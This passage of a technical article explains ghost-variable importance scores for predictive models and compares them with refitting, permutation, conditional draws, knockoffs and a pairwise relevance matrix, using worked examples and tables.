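The argument only requires f to be linear in Z when the other inputs are fixed, so it also covers products of Z with other inputs. In the earlier example, where Y = ZW + noise and Q is a noisy copy of Z with correlation ρ, the ghost scores are 1 for W, 1 − ρ² for Z and 0 for Q, the same as the losses from refitting.

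With real samples, refitting without Z and the ghost method differ slightly. If the analyst uses least squares throughout, the refitted model's predictions for the test sample equal those of the original model with Z replaced by a prediction from the other inputs. The methods differ only in that refitting estimates this prediction on the training sample, while the ghost method estimates it on the test sample.

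### The link to the F-statistic

Regression software reports a t-value for each coefficient, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. The square of the t-value is the F-statistic for the hypothesis that the true coefficient is zero. Delicado and Peña prove that, when both the predictor and the ghost are least-squares linear regressions,

ghost score / residual variance ≈ F / n₁

where n₁ is the number of training rows. The relative error of the approximation shrinks like 1/√n, with n the size of the smaller of the two samples. In the scaled version of the score, the one in the journal article, this becomes simply F/n₁.

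The F-statistic equals β̂² · n₁ · v₁ / σ̂², where β̂ is the estimated coefficient of Z, σ̂² is the residual variance of the model, and v₁ is the variance of Z in the training sample that the other variables don't explain. The ghost score equals β̂² · v₂, where v₂ is the same unexplained variance in the test sample. Since v₁ and v₂ estimate the same quantity, the ghost score in large samples is approximately the F-statistic times σ̂² / n₁.

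Delicado and Peña used the running example as their first test, with 2,000 training rows and 1,000 test rows.

| Variable | t-value | F / 2,000 | Measured ghost score | Exact ghost score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 43.5 | 0.948 | 0.926 | 1 |
| X2 | 14.5 | 0.105 | 0.106 | 0.0975 |
| X3 | 13.6 | 0.093 | 0.090 | 0.0975 |

The residual variance is close to 1 here, so F/n₁ and the unscaled score are directly comparable, and they agree to within about 3%.

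The theorem also supplies a threshold. A score counts as different from zero at significance level α if it exceeds

(the 1 − α quantile of the F distribution) × σ̂² / n₁

where the F distribution has 1 and n₁ − p − 1 degrees of freedom for p inputs. At the 1% level the quantile is about 6.65, so in this example the threshold is 0.0033 and X2 passes it by a factor of thirty. The same threshold demands more of a variable that others can predict. The estimated coefficient of X1 has to be larger than about 0.06 to pass, and that of X2 larger than about 0.18. The threshold also falls as the training sample grows. With 200,000 rows it would be 0.000033, and a variable could clear it while contributing next to nothing to the predictions.

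Delicado and Peña suggest multiplying the scaled score by n₁ for any predictor and treating the result as a "pseudo F-statistic". For a forest or a neural network, no theorem gives the distribution of this statistic when the variable is irrelevant, so the threshold's error rate is unknown.

Even in an additive model, the link between ghost scores and F-values is looser. One such model was fitted to the logarithm of the rent in 16,480 flat and house advertisements from Madrid and Barcelona. Floor area had a much higher ghost score than the price level of the district, but the district had the higher F-value, 699 against 569. This is probably partly because the software divides the F-value of a curve by roughly the number of parameters the curve uses, about 2 for the district and 9 for floor area. Multiplying back gives about 1,400 for the district and 5,060 for floor area, the same ranking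 as the ghost scores.

### Predictors that curve

Let f = Z², with Z standard normal and independent of the other inputs, and suppose that f is the true regression function. The ghost of Z, its prediction from the other inputs, is 0, so substituting it changes the output from Z² to 0. The mean squared change is 3. If the model is refitted without Z, its best prediction is the mean of Z², which is 1, and the mean squared error rises by the variance of Z², which is 2. Shuffling Z gives twice that variance, 4. The three methods give different values even though f depends on only one input and that input is independent of the others.

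The extra unit in the ghost score has a general explanation. Let g be the output of f when it receives the ghost, and split the change into two parts:

f − g = [f − E(f | X)] + [E(f | X) − g]

The part in the first bracket averages to zero for every value of X, and the part in the second depends on X alone, so their product averages to zero. Squaring and averaging gives

ghost score = E[Var(f | X)] + E[(E(f | X) − g)²]

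When f is the true regression function, the first term on the right is the refitting score under a perfect refit. The second is a penalty for evaluating f at the variable's average value given the others, when the best prediction without that variable is the average of f over its possible values given the others. This penalty cannot be negative, so with a correct f the ghost score is never lower than the refitting score.

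Statisticians who work on missing data have studied the same penalty, because replacing a value by its ghost is the same as filling in a missing value with its conditional mean. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (Josse, Prost and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example with Y = X1² + noise and X1 uniform between 0 and 1. When X1 is missing, putting its mean of 1/2 into the true function gives 1/4, while the best prediction is 1/3. The ghost importance score would then be 0.096 and the refitting score 0.089, a gap of 8%, compared with 50% for the normal variable.

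Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, bound the gap. For a single variable, E(f | X) − g lies between half the smallest and half the largest second derivative of f in Z, each multiplied by Var(Z | X). The gap is therefore large only if f curves sharply in Z and the other inputs predict Z badly. For f = Z², the second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the gap is exactly Var(Z | X), which is 1 in the independent case.

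The ghost score is closest to the refitting score when inputs are strongly correlated, which is also when the shuffling score is furthest from it. If Z has a correlation of 0.95 with another input, Var(Z | X) falls to 0.0975 and the penalty to 0.0095. The ghost score is then 0.380 and the refitting score 0.371, while shuffling still gives 4.

Le Morvan and colleagues saw this pattern in simulations with 50 normally distributed inputs and half the values deleted. They filled in the missing values with their exact conditional means and applied the true regression function, which ruled out estimation error. When that function was gently curved, the result was close to the best possible predictor. When it was wavy or had sudden breaks, the result was close only if the inputs were strongly correlated. Replacing about 25 values per row is a harder test than a ghost score, which replaces one, but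 the simulations isolate the effect of curvature.

Another substitute value can work better than the prediction. For f = Z² and an independent Z, substituting 1 instead of 0 gives a score of 2, which matches refitting. But the right value depends on f, and Le Morvan and colleagues give a function, x2² − 3·x2, for which no continuous rule produces it. Josse and colleagues prove that averaging the true function's outputs over many random draws of Z, conditional on the other inputs, recovers the best prediction. This requires a model of the whole conditional distribution of Z, while the ghost needs only the conditional mean.

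A check that needs less computation is to average the prediction change without squaring it. This signed average is zero if g equals E(f | X). If the average is not zero, the ghost score exceeds E[Var(f | X)] by at least the square of the average. For f = Z², the signed average is 1, and subtracting 1² from the ghost score of 3 gives the refitting score of 2. The check can miss a difference between g and E(f | X) that is positive in some rows and negative in others. With f = Z³ and a correlation of 0.5 between Z and another input, the signed average is zero although the ghost score is 13.9 and the refitting score is 12.7.

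### When the average value cannot occur

The ghost avoids impossible combinations by staying in the middle of the data, but this can fail when no data lie there. Suppose Z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independent of the other inputs, and let f = Z². Every real row gets the output 1, so Z is irrelevant to the predictions. Shuffling and refitting both give Z a score of 0, shuffling because every shuffled value is still +1 or −1. But the ghost of Z is 0, a value that no row has. Since f returns 0 there, every prediction changes by 1, and Z scores 1, the same as X1 in the running example.

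The data do not determine what f should return at Z = 0. For example, every function in the family f = 1 + c(Z² − 1) returns 1 on every real row, but the ghost score is c², which is 0 for c = 0 and 9 for c = 3. Training data in which Z is only +1 or −1 give no reason to prefer either function. Shuffling has the same extrapolation problem, but here correlation does not explain it.

The other inputs can reduce this distortion. If one of them matches Z in 90% of rows, the ghost becomes +0.8 or −0.8, and the score of f = Z² falls from 1 to 0.13. The distortion depends on whether Z still has two separate clusters of values once the other inputs are known. For a pump that runs at about 10% or 90% of its capacity, the ghost is near 50% if no other input indicates the pump's state, and near the true value if one does.

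The same happens when two inputs have a curved relation. If the points (X1, X2) lie on a circle around zero, then for each X1 the value of X2 is equally likely to be positive or negative. The ghost of X2 is 0, and the altered point falls inside the circle, where there are no data. Delicado and Peña included a curved relation in their 2023 simulations, but they placed the points on two opposite quarters of a thin ring. Almost every value of X1 goes with a narrow range of X2 there, so this design could not reveal this weakness.

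Variables coded 0 or 1 are the most common case. One of the 16 inputs in the rent data is 1 for Barcelona and 0 for Madrid, and its ghost might be 0.4 for a particular flat. This does no harm in a linear predictor, because the coefficient multiplies 0.4 like any other number. The match with refitting and the F-statistic still holds.

With a decision tree, the ghost score can depend on where the split falls between the observed values of Z. Suppose Z is 1 in 30% of rows and 0 in the rest, Z is independent of the other inputs, and the tree returns 1 if Z is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The ghost is 0.3 in every row, which the tree treats as 0. The output changes in the 30% of rows where Z is 1, so the ghost score is 0.30. The refitting score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the shuffling score is 0.42. If the split were at 0.2, the tree would make the same prediction for every real row, but it would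 treat the ghost as 1 and the ghost score would be 0.70.

| Predictor and input | Ghost score | Refitting score | Shuffling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = Z, Z standard normal and independent | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| f = Z², Z standard normal and independent | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| f = Z², Z correlated at 0.95 with another input | 0.380 | 0.371 | 4 |
| f = Z², Z equal to +1 or −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| f = 1 if Z > 0.5, Z equal to 1 in 30% of rows | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

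If a variable is 0/1, a logistic regression predicts the probability that it is 1, so the ghost stays between 0 and 1, while a linear regression can put it outside that range. Neither gives a value that a real row could have. Rounding the ghost to 0 or 1 fixes this, but in the linear case the score then no longer matches the one from refitting without the variable. For example, if f = Z and 30% of the values of Z are 1, the rounded ghost is always 0 and the score is 0.30, while the unrounded ghost and refitting both give 0.21.

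### The regression that produces the ghost

An analyst has to estimate the conditional mean with a regression. If the regression is too simple, the ghost is further from Z than it should be, and the score for a linear predictor is too high. In the earlier example with X1 uniform between −1 and 1, X2 = X1² and f = x2, a linear regression gives X2 a constant ghost, 1/3, and a score of 0.09. An additive regression fits the curve, and the score is 0. Refitting also depended on the kind of model, but with ghost variables the analyst chooses a regression among the inputs, which is often easier to check than a second version of f.

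A regression with too many inputs errs in the other direction, making the leftover variance too small. With p inputs in all and n₂ test rows, the leftover variance from least squares averages (n₂ − p)/n₂ of its true value. In a simulation by Delicado and Peña with 200 inputs and 1,000 test rows, this fraction is 0.8. With only 200 test rows, the regressions would reproduce every variable exactly and all the ghost scores would be zero. The shrinkage is the same for every variable and doesn't change the ranking while n₂ is well above p, but it matters for the F threshold. A lasso, or a regression fitted on separate rows, avoids it.

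The newest application is *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series* (Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado, 2026), which scores the inputs of forecasting models that predict the next value of a series from its past values, or lags. The ghost of each lag is its prediction from the remaining lags by linear regression.

One of their simulated series sets each value to 0.4 times the previous value, minus 0.5 times the value three steps back, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second lag has no direct effect. For a forecaster that has learned this rule exactly and uses only the first three lags, the formula β²E[Var(Z | X)] gives scores of 0.053 for lag 1, 0 for lag 2 and 0.083 for lag 3. In their plots for a fitted classical time-series model and for a neural network, lags 1 and 3 score well above the rest.

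Cardenas and colleagues compared the linear ghosts with another substitute, the forecasting model's own one-step forecast of the lag. Both worked about equally well in the simple linear series. The forecasts worked better in a series where lags 1, 12 and 13 affect the outcome through curves and a switch between two regimes. They judged this by whether the plots identified the lags used in the simulation, so the comparison does not measure how much accuracy a linear ghost loses. They also warn that forecasts from a poor model would be misleading substitutes, a risk that a separate regression on the lags avoids.

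### One fit instead of many

Ghost variables are most useful in practice when f takes a lot of computation to train. For the neural network in the rent example, Delicado and Peña tried 12 settings, each with tenfold cross-validation, for a total of 120 fits before the final one. Repeating this with each of the 16 inputs deleted in turn would take about 1,900 more. The ghost method needs 16 ordinary regressions and 16 runs of the finished network, and it works for any predictor that accepts new inputs.

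The theory behind the ghost score is strongest in linear regression, where the score is least needed because it reproduces the F-statistic that the software already reports. For networks and forests, where software reports no such statistic, the ghost score is no longer guaranteed to equal the refitting score. The bound on the gap between them is small when the predictor is close to linear in Z or the other inputs predict Z well. The signed average of the prediction change gives some warning when the gap is large. Two-valued and two-peaked inputs need a separate check.

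According to the abstract of the 2023 article, ghost variables give results similar to refitting in linear models and outperform random permutations. Whether "outperform" is the right word depends on the aim. Dorador (2025), in *One Permutation Is All You Need*, distinguishes how replaceable a variable is within a class of models from how much one fitted model relies on it. Dorador lists ghost variables as an efficient alternative to refitting for measuring replaceability, and argues that shuffling doesn't deserve criticism for ignoring correlation, because a score of how much a fixed model relies on a variable should ignore correlation.

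If x1 and x2 are identical, the ghost of each is the other, so both score 0, as they do with refitting. But the model f = ½x1 + ½x2 uses both, and shuffling either one changes its predictions. A ghost score of 0 therefore does not prove that a lending model makes no use of an applicant's postcode.

A positive ghost score is harder to disguise than a positive shuffling score. Switching the predictor to x1 + 2·x3 whenever x2 and x3 differ by more than 1 hid X2 from shuffling, but it only lowers X2's ghost score from 0.0975 to about 0.096, because the ghost of X2 almost never differs from x3 by that much. Changing what f returns at the ghost values cannot hide X2 either. Whatever f returns there depends only on the other inputs, so its mean squared difference from the real predictions is at least E[Var(f | X)]. To lower that minimum, the model's owner would have to change the predictions for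 real applicants.

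## Which other substitutes are used, and how do their scores differ?

A ghost variable can take a value that no real row has. A conditional draw avoids this because it is sampled from the variable's distribution among rows with the same values of all the other variables. In the running example, a conditional draw for X2 is 0.95·X3 plus fresh normal noise with variance 0.0975. If x3 is 1.1, the ghost of x2 is always 1.045, while conditional draws scatter around 1.045 with a standard deviation of 0.31.

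Conditional draws give X2 a score of 0.195, compared with 2 for shuffling and 0.0975 for the ghost. With real data, nobody knows the exact distribution of one variable given the others, and most alternatives to shuffling and ghosts approximate it.

### Why a conditional draw scores twice as much as a ghost

Let Z be the variable, X the other inputs and Z′ the draw. Among rows with the same X, the real value Z and the draw Z′ are independent values from one distribution. Their means cancel and their variances add, so in a linear predictor with coefficient β the prediction change is

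E[β²(Z − Z′)²] = 2β² · E[Var(Z | X)]

The ghost score is half of this, because the ghost adds no random variation of its own.

The factor of two also holds for nonlinear predictors. Given X, the outputs f(Z, X) and f(Z′, X) are independent with the same distribution, so the prediction change is 2E[Var(f | X)]. If f is the true regression function, this is exactly twice the refitting score after a perfect refit, even where f is curved and the ghost score is too high. For example, if f = Z² and Z is +1 or −1, every conditional draw is +1 or −1, so the score is correctly 0, while the ghost score is 1.

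Wang, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *LUCID*, compute this score for each row. They replace a variable in one row by many conditional draws, average the squared change in the output and split the result into two parts:

score of a row = Var[f(Z′, x)] + (f(z, x) − E[f(Z′, x)])²

The variance term measures how much the output varies over the plausible values of Z. The squared term measures how far the actual output is from the average over those values, and it equals the row's refitting score if the refit is perfect. For a row with x2 = 1.0 and x3 = 1.1, the variance term is 0.0975 and the squared term is 0.002. For a row with x2 = −1.2 and x3 = −1.0, the variance term is still 0.0975, but the squared term is 0.0625. The two terms have the same average over all rows, which gives the factor of two, but they can rank the variables differently within a single row.

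Scores for individual rows can show differences that an average hides. In a predictor that returns x1 when x3 is positive and x2 otherwise, X1 scores exactly 0 in every row where x3 is negative. Refitting gives those rows small nonzero scores because the refitted model has its own errors. In hourly bicycle-rental data, the hour of the day scores highest during the morning and evening commutes on working days, and this pattern almost disappears on other days.

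### Shuffling within cells

One approximation to a conditional draw is to shuffle a variable only among rows whose other variables are similar. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, take the groups from the forest itself. For each tree and each variable Z, the procedure is:

1. Measure the tree's error on its out-of-bag rows.
2. Choose the variables to condition on. In their experiments these were the ones with a correlation of at least 0.2 with Z.
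3. Find every value at which the tree splits one of those variables, and cut the whole input space at each of them. The cuts form a grid of cells.
4. Shuffle Z among the out-of-bag rows within each cell.
5. Measure the error again, and average the increase over all trees.

The method needs no model of the inputs, but the score depends on the size of the cells. In the running example, the variance of X2 within a cell is 0.0975 plus 0.9025 times the variance of X3 within that cell. X2 scores 2 with no cuts, 0.85 with one cut at the middle of X3, 0.45 with four cells containing equal numbers of rows, and 0.29 with eight such cells, which is still about 50% above the exact score of 0.195.

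Cells that are too small make the score too low instead. A row alone in its cell keeps its own value, and two rows sharing a cell swap values only half the time. In general, cells of m rows shrink the score to (m − 1)/m of its proper size.

Strobl and colleagues tested the method on a linear model with 12 normal inputs. Four inputs were correlated at 0.9 and had coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0, and four independent inputs had the same coefficients with negative signs. Ordinary shuffling greatly overstated the importance of the correlated inputs. After conditioning, the two correlated inputs with coefficient 5 scored almost the same as their independent counterparts, which the researchers considered closer to the true pattern.

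Exact conditional draws would not produce this tie. Each correlated input has only 0.13 of its variance left once the other three are known, so in the true function it would score 2 × 25 × 0.13, or about 6.6, against 50 for an independent input. Ordinary shuffling gives a tie in the true function. The cells were probably fine enough to offset some of the forest's bias towards correlated inputs, but too coarse to remove most of the information those inputs share.

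Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, describe four faults in the software for this method. The software was slow, and its scores varied more between simulated data sets than sampling could explain. When choosing the variables to condition on, it missed U-shaped relations between continuous variables, and it selected more variables as the sample grew, even when the relations were very weak.

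Their replacement, the R package permimp, makes the choice separately for each tree. It divides every variable into categories at the tree's split points and tests each pair with a chi-squared test, which can detect any kind of dependence between categories. On a data set of 310 amino-acid sequences, it was over ten times faster and gave similar scores.

Another variable joins the grid if one minus its p-value in the test exceeds a threshold s. With s = 1, no variable joins and the method is ordinary shuffling. The old default of 0.2 lets in about 80% of unrelated variables, and the new default of 0.95 lets in about 5%. In their simulations, lowering s below 0.8 shrank the scores but did not change their pattern. They recommend computing the scores at several thresholds, because how the scores change across thresholds may be more informative than any single set.

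### Learned subgroups

Both of these methods work only for forests. In *Model-agnostic Feature Importance and Effects with Dependent Features*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) build the groups separately from the predictor. They train one decision tree per variable to predict that variable from the others, and each leaf becomes a group. They then shuffle the variable within each leaf, run f again and average the increase in error over all rows. By default each leaf has at least 30 rows, so the loss from small groups is at most about 3%.

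An ordinary regression tree splits the data into groups with different means, so it finds no split if only the spread of a variable depends on the other variables. Molnar and colleagues also use transformation trees, which model the whole distribution and can split on differences in spread or shape.

Each subgroup has a readable description, such as "x3 above 0.5", so the analyst can see which variables limited the shuffling. Shuffling within a subgroup gives a score for that group alone. The approach is exact only if the shuffled variable is independent of the others within each subgroup. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) also notes that the data must separate into such subgroups. The readings of two thermometers that rise together smoothly do not separate this way, so a tree can only approximate their relation in steps.

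Wang and colleagues compared each method's row scores, including the subgroup scores, with the exact ones in simulations. When the simulation had interactions, the subgroup scores had a mean squared error of 83.3, no better than the 83.1 for ordinary shuffling. Wang and colleagues' own estimator had an error of 0.4.

### Estimating the whole distribution

Another option is to draw the substitute from a model of the variable's distribution given the other inputs. If all inputs are jointly normal, linear regression gives the mean of the draws, and its residual variance gives their variance. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici suggested a version that does not assume normality, in which the analyst predicts the variable from the others and adds the residual from a randomly chosen row.

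Pooling the residuals assumes that their spread doesn't depend on the other inputs. Wang and colleagues test this with a variable Z that has mean 0 and variance x² when the other input is x, where x itself is standard normal. For the predictor f = Z, the exact score of a row is z² + x², but pooled residuals give z² + 1. Both average to 2, so the overall score is correct but the row scores are wrong. When f is nonlinear, the errors may not average out. For f = Z², pooled residuals give an overall score of 16, while exact conditional draws give 12.

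More flexible models also estimate the shape of the distribution. Tansey and colleagues (2022) use a mixture density network, a neural network that outputs the parameters of a mixture of normal curves. With five curves, it needs 14 outputs for each variable: five means, five spreads and four weights. Delicado and Peña tried it on the ten-variable linear model that Hooker and colleagues used to study shuffling. It ranked the variables much as ghost variables did, but it took so long that they dropped it from later simulations. The median ghost score was 70% of the score from the draws. It would be 50% in a linear model with exact draws, so the forest's shape or errors in the estimated distributions must explain the difference.

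An adversarial random forest models all the variables jointly. The algorithm makes fake rows by shuffling each column and trains a forest to tell them from real ones. It then makes more realistic fakes by shuffling within the forest's leaves, and repeats until the forest can no longer separate real from fake. The variables are then nearly independent within each leaf, so the algorithm can fit a simple distribution to each one separately. To draw a substitute value for a row, it picks a leaf that fits the row's other values and samples from it. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) describes a setting that moves the score anywhere between full conditioning and ordinary shuffling. Larger leaves bring it closer to shuffling, because sampling from a single leaf with all the rows would ignore the other variables.

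Modelling the joint distribution gets harder as variables are added, even irrelevant ones. When Wang and colleagues added 5, 10 and 20 columns of noise to their simulations, the error of the adversarial forest rose sharply. The error of DR-BART, the method they prefer, was much more stable. DR-BART adds up many small trees to model one variable's distribution given the others. It also produces a range of plausible distributions, and therefore an interval for each score. Across five simulations, DR-BART had the best average rank, 1.8 against 2.8 for the adversarial forest. Ordinary shuffling had a smaller error than DR-BART where the inputs were independent, because there was no dependence to account for.

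A poor model of the inputs distorts the scores from conditional draws more than those from ghosts. Suppose an analyst estimates the correlation between X2 and X3 as 0.8 instead of 0.95. The ghost becomes 0.8·X3, and the ghost score of X2 rises from 0.0975 to 0.12. The conditional draws also include too much noise, with a variance of 0.36, so their score rises from 0.195 to 0.48.

When importance is scored by the rise in error, a good model or a good sampler is enough to detect an irrelevant variable, which *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) describes as double robustness. If f ignores the variable, no substitute can change the output. If the draws are exact and the variable adds no information about Y given the others, rows with the drawn values have the same distribution as real rows, so the average error stays the same even if f uses the variable. The prediction change can still be nonzero in this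 second case.

### Knockoffs

A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a variable that carries no information about Y beyond what the real inputs carry. By definition, swapping any set of variables with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the variables and knockoffs unchanged. Barber and Candès introduced knockoffs in 2015 to limit false discoveries when choosing among many variables, and Candès and colleagues extended them to random inputs in 2018. Hooker and colleagues later used them as substitutes in importance scores.

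For normal inputs with covariance matrix Σ, the covariance between the variables and their knockoffs must be Σ − D, where D is a diagonal matrix and 2Σ − D has no negative eigenvalues. Larger entries in D make the knockoffs less like the originals. For two variables with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the largest usual entry is s = min(2(1 − ρ), 1). In the running example s is 0.1, and the knockoff of X2 is

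−0.026·X2 + 0.974·X3 + noise with variance 0.097

Unlike a ghost or a conditional draw, it depends on the value it replaces. Delicado and Peña use a pair of normal variables, X2 and X3 in the table, to show that the three substitutes differ.

| Substitute for X2 | Variance | Correlation with X2 | Mean squared distance from X2 | Distance if ρ = 0.95 | Distance if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
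| Ghost variable | ρ² | ρ | 1 − ρ² | 0.0975 | 0.75 |
| Conditional draw | 1 | ρ² | 2(1 − ρ²) | 0.195 | 1.5 |
| Knockoff | 1 | 1 − s | 2s | 0.2 | 2 |
| Shuffled value | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For a linear predictor with a coefficient of 1, the score equals the distance. At a correlation of 0.95, the knockoff and the conditional draw have almost the same score. At 0.5, the knockoff scores as much as a shuffled value, although it keeps the correct relation with X3 and creates no unusual combinations. This happens because, given X3, the knockoff tends to fall below its expected value when X2 is above its own.

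The substitutes also differ when an analyst replaces X2 and X3 at once. Their knockoffs keep the correlation ρ, while separate conditional draws have a correlation of only ρ³, which is 0.86 for ρ = 0.95 and 0.125 for ρ = 0.5. Replacing a group therefore requires drawing all its members together.

Knockoff scores also depend on the choice of D. If an analyst uses the same entry for every variable in the running example, that entry cannot exceed 0.1, so X1 scores 0.2, the same as X2. Giving X1 its own entry of 1 raises its score to 2. Both choices satisfy the definition.

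The usual knockoff software matches only the means and covariances of the inputs, which is enough for normally distributed data. When Delicado and Peña placed two inputs on opposite quarters of a thin ring, these knockoffs gave results about midway between refitting and ordinary shuffling. Ghost variables from an additive regression gave results close to those from the true conditional distribution.

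### Conditioning on only some of the variables

*Relative Feature Importance* (2020) lets the analyst choose a set G of other variables to condition on, and draws the substitute from the variable's distribution given G. Burk and colleagues point out that an empty G gives the shuffling score and a G containing all the other variables gives the conditional score.

In the running example, X2 scores 2 if G contains only X1, which is unrelated to X2, and 0.195 if G contains X3. If the example also had an outdoor sensor correlated at 0.8 with X2, conditioning on that sensor alone would give X2 a score of 2 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.72.

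Debeer and Strobl give an example where the choice of G matters, though they do not use this method for it. A company has an established screening test for a disease and two new tests, only one of which can be used alongside the established one. The company needs to know what each new test adds to the established test. For a given predictor, putting only the established test in G answers this, whereas full conditioning would also lower the new tests' scores for resembling each other. The draws can still create unusual combinations with variables outside G, so the score depends partly on extrapolation unless those variables are unrelated to the one being replaced.

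### Shuffling and then refitting

Hooker and colleagues also studied a method that shuffles the variable in the training data and fits a new predictor to the result. The shuffled column contains no information about Y, so the best new predictor ignores it and has the same error as one fitted without the variable. X2 therefore scores 0.0975, the same as under LOCO. Conditional draws in the training data give the same limit, because they add no information about Y to what the other inputs contain.

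Replacing a variable with a useless column, rather than deleting it, keeps the number of inputs the same, so settings that depend on this number need not change. But the predictor must be refitted for every variable, and a flexible predictor may fit noise in the useless column, which raises its error.

### The scores side by side

The table gives the exact scores in the running example, assuming a perfect fit and exact estimates of whatever each method requires.

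| Method | What the analyst must estimate | Score of X1 | Score of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Shuffling within four equal cells of X3 | The cells | 2 | 0.45 |
| Knockoff, with a separate entry for X1 | The joint distribution of the inputs | 2 | 0.20 |
| Conditional draw | The distribution of each variable given the others | 2 | 0.195 |
| Ghost variable | The mean of each variable given the others | 1 | 0.0975 |
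| Shuffling, then refitting | A new predictor for each variable | 1 | 0.0975 |
| Refitting without the variable (LOCO) | A new predictor for each variable | 1 | 0.0975 |

Every method except plain shuffling ranks X1 above X2. With these methods, X1's score is about 10 times X2's, or 4.5 times with shuffling within cells. Scores from conditional draws must be halved to be comparable with ghost or refitting scores. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) finds lower scores with restricted than with unrestricted shuffling on the ten-variable model.

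### Software in 2026

The R package xplainfi, by Burk and colleagues, includes shuffling, conditional and relative importance, and refitting. Of the nine R and Python packages they compare, only xplainfi and the Python package fippy have conditional and relative importance. The xplainfi manual, mlr-org's *Feature Importance Methods for Global Explanations* (2026), lists five ways to produce the substitutes.

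| Sampler | How it chooses a value | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Linear prediction plus normal noise | Numeric variables only; values can fall outside the possible range |
| Conditional inference tree (experimental) | A value from a training row in the same leaf, with at least 7 rows per leaf | Repeated values if leaves are small |
| Nearest neighbours | A value from one of the 5 most similar rows | Sensitive to the number of neighbours |
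| Adversarial random forest (default) | A draw from the fitted joint distribution, using 10 trees | More computation |
| Knockoff | A normal knockoff, unless the user supplies another kind | No choice of conditioning set |

Burk and colleagues demonstrate the package on 5,000 simulated rows. One input has a coefficient of 2, and a second, correlated with it at 0.8, has no effect. For a random forest, shuffling gave the two inputs scores of 6.67 and 0.15, and knockoffs gave them 3.06 and 0.004. If the model were the true function, the first input would score exactly 8 with shuffling and 3.2 with knockoffs, and the second would score 0 with both.

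## What do the off-diagonal entries of the relevance matrix mean?

All the scores compared so far give one number per variable, so they can rank X2 and X3 equally low without showing that the two are connected. The relevance matrix of Delicado and Peña adds a number for every pair, which measures whether the prediction changes from substituting one variable and those from substituting the other vary together across rows. This requires no further runs of the predictor, because the matrix reuses the prediction changes that a ghost score squares and averages.

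In the running example, the entry for X2 and X3 is about −0.09. It measures how much two separate substitutions overlap, not the effect of losing both variables, which increases the error by 3.9.

### Building the matrix

1. For each variable, subtract the outputs with its ghost from the original outputs, and keep the signs instead of squaring.
2. Write the differences in a table A, with one row per test case and one column per variable.
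3. For each pair of variables, multiply the two columns row by row and average the products. These averages are the entries of the relevance matrix V.

In matrix notation, V = AᵀA/n₂, where n₂ is the number of test rows. The three rows used earlier give the table A below, using 0 as the ghost of x1, 0.95·x3 as the ghost of x2 and 0.95·x2 as the ghost of x3.

| Row | x1 | x2 | x3 | Change for X1 | Change for X2 | Change for X3 | Product for X2 and X3 |
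|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | −0.045 | 0.150 | −0.007 |
| B | 0.5 | −1.2 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.250 | 0.140 | −0.035 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.100 | −0.095 | −0.010 |

The entry for X2 and X3 is the average of the last column, −0.017. The diagonal entries come from multiplying a column by itself, so they are the ghost scores. For X2 the score is 0.025, as before.

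The absolute value of an off-diagonal entry is at most the square root of the product of the two variables' ghost scores. If both scores are near zero, the entry is too, even if the variables matter a lot together.

### The model for the idea

Peña and Yohai (1991), in *The Detection of Influential Subsets in Linear Regression Using an Influence Matrix*, had used the same construction for data points instead of variables. A regression with several outliers suffers from masking: deleting one outlier barely moves the fit, because the others still pull it the same way. Peña and Yohai delete each point in turn, record how all the fitted values change, and average the products of these changes for every pair of points. The diagonal of the resulting matrix holds Cook's statistics, a standard measure of how far the fit moves when one point is deleted.

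One of their examples has 24 observations of international phone calls in Belgium, six of them outliers. The largest Cook's statistic for any single point is only 0.27, but deleting the six outliers together gives 6.74. The matrix's first eigenvector, a set of weights on the 24 points, is large and negative for the six outliers, large and positive for the last four points and close to zero for the other 14. The last four points are good data, so the eigenvector separates the groups but does not show which one contains the outliers.

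X2 and X3 mask each other in a similar way, since the predictor can lose either one and recover most of it from the other. The analogy with outliers fails for exact copies. Deleting one of two identical outliers still changes the fit, because two points influence it more than one does, but removing one of two identical inputs does not reduce the predictor's accuracy.

### The entries in a linear model

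For a least-squares linear predictor with least-squares ghosts, Theorem 2 of Delicado and Peña gives every entry:

V_jj = β_j² · σ_j²

V_jk = −β_j · β_k · σ_j · σ_k · ρ_jk (for j ≠ k)

Here β_j is the coefficient of variable j, and the residual variance σ_j² is the variance left in that variable after regressing it on all the other inputs in the test sample. The partial correlation ρ_jk is the correlation between variables j and k after removing the linear effect of all the other inputs. An off-diagonal entry thus combines how strongly the predictor uses both variables, how much of each the other inputs leave unexplained, and the partial correlation between the two.

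In the running example, X1 is unrelated to the other two, so the partial correlation of X2 and X3 is their ordinary correlation, ρ = 0.95. The changes are X2 − ρX3 and X3 − ρX2, and the average of their product is

ρ − ρ − ρ + ρ³ = −ρ(1 − ρ²) = −0.0926

The matrix that Delicado and Peña computed from their simulated data comes close to the exact one, shown here in brackets.

| | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
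| X1 | 0.9259 (1) | 0.0003 (0) | 0.0005 (0) |
| X2 | 0.0003 (0) | 0.1055 (0.0975) | −0.0924 (−0.0926) |
| X3 | 0.0005 (0) | −0.0924 (−0.0926) | 0.0898 (0.0975) |

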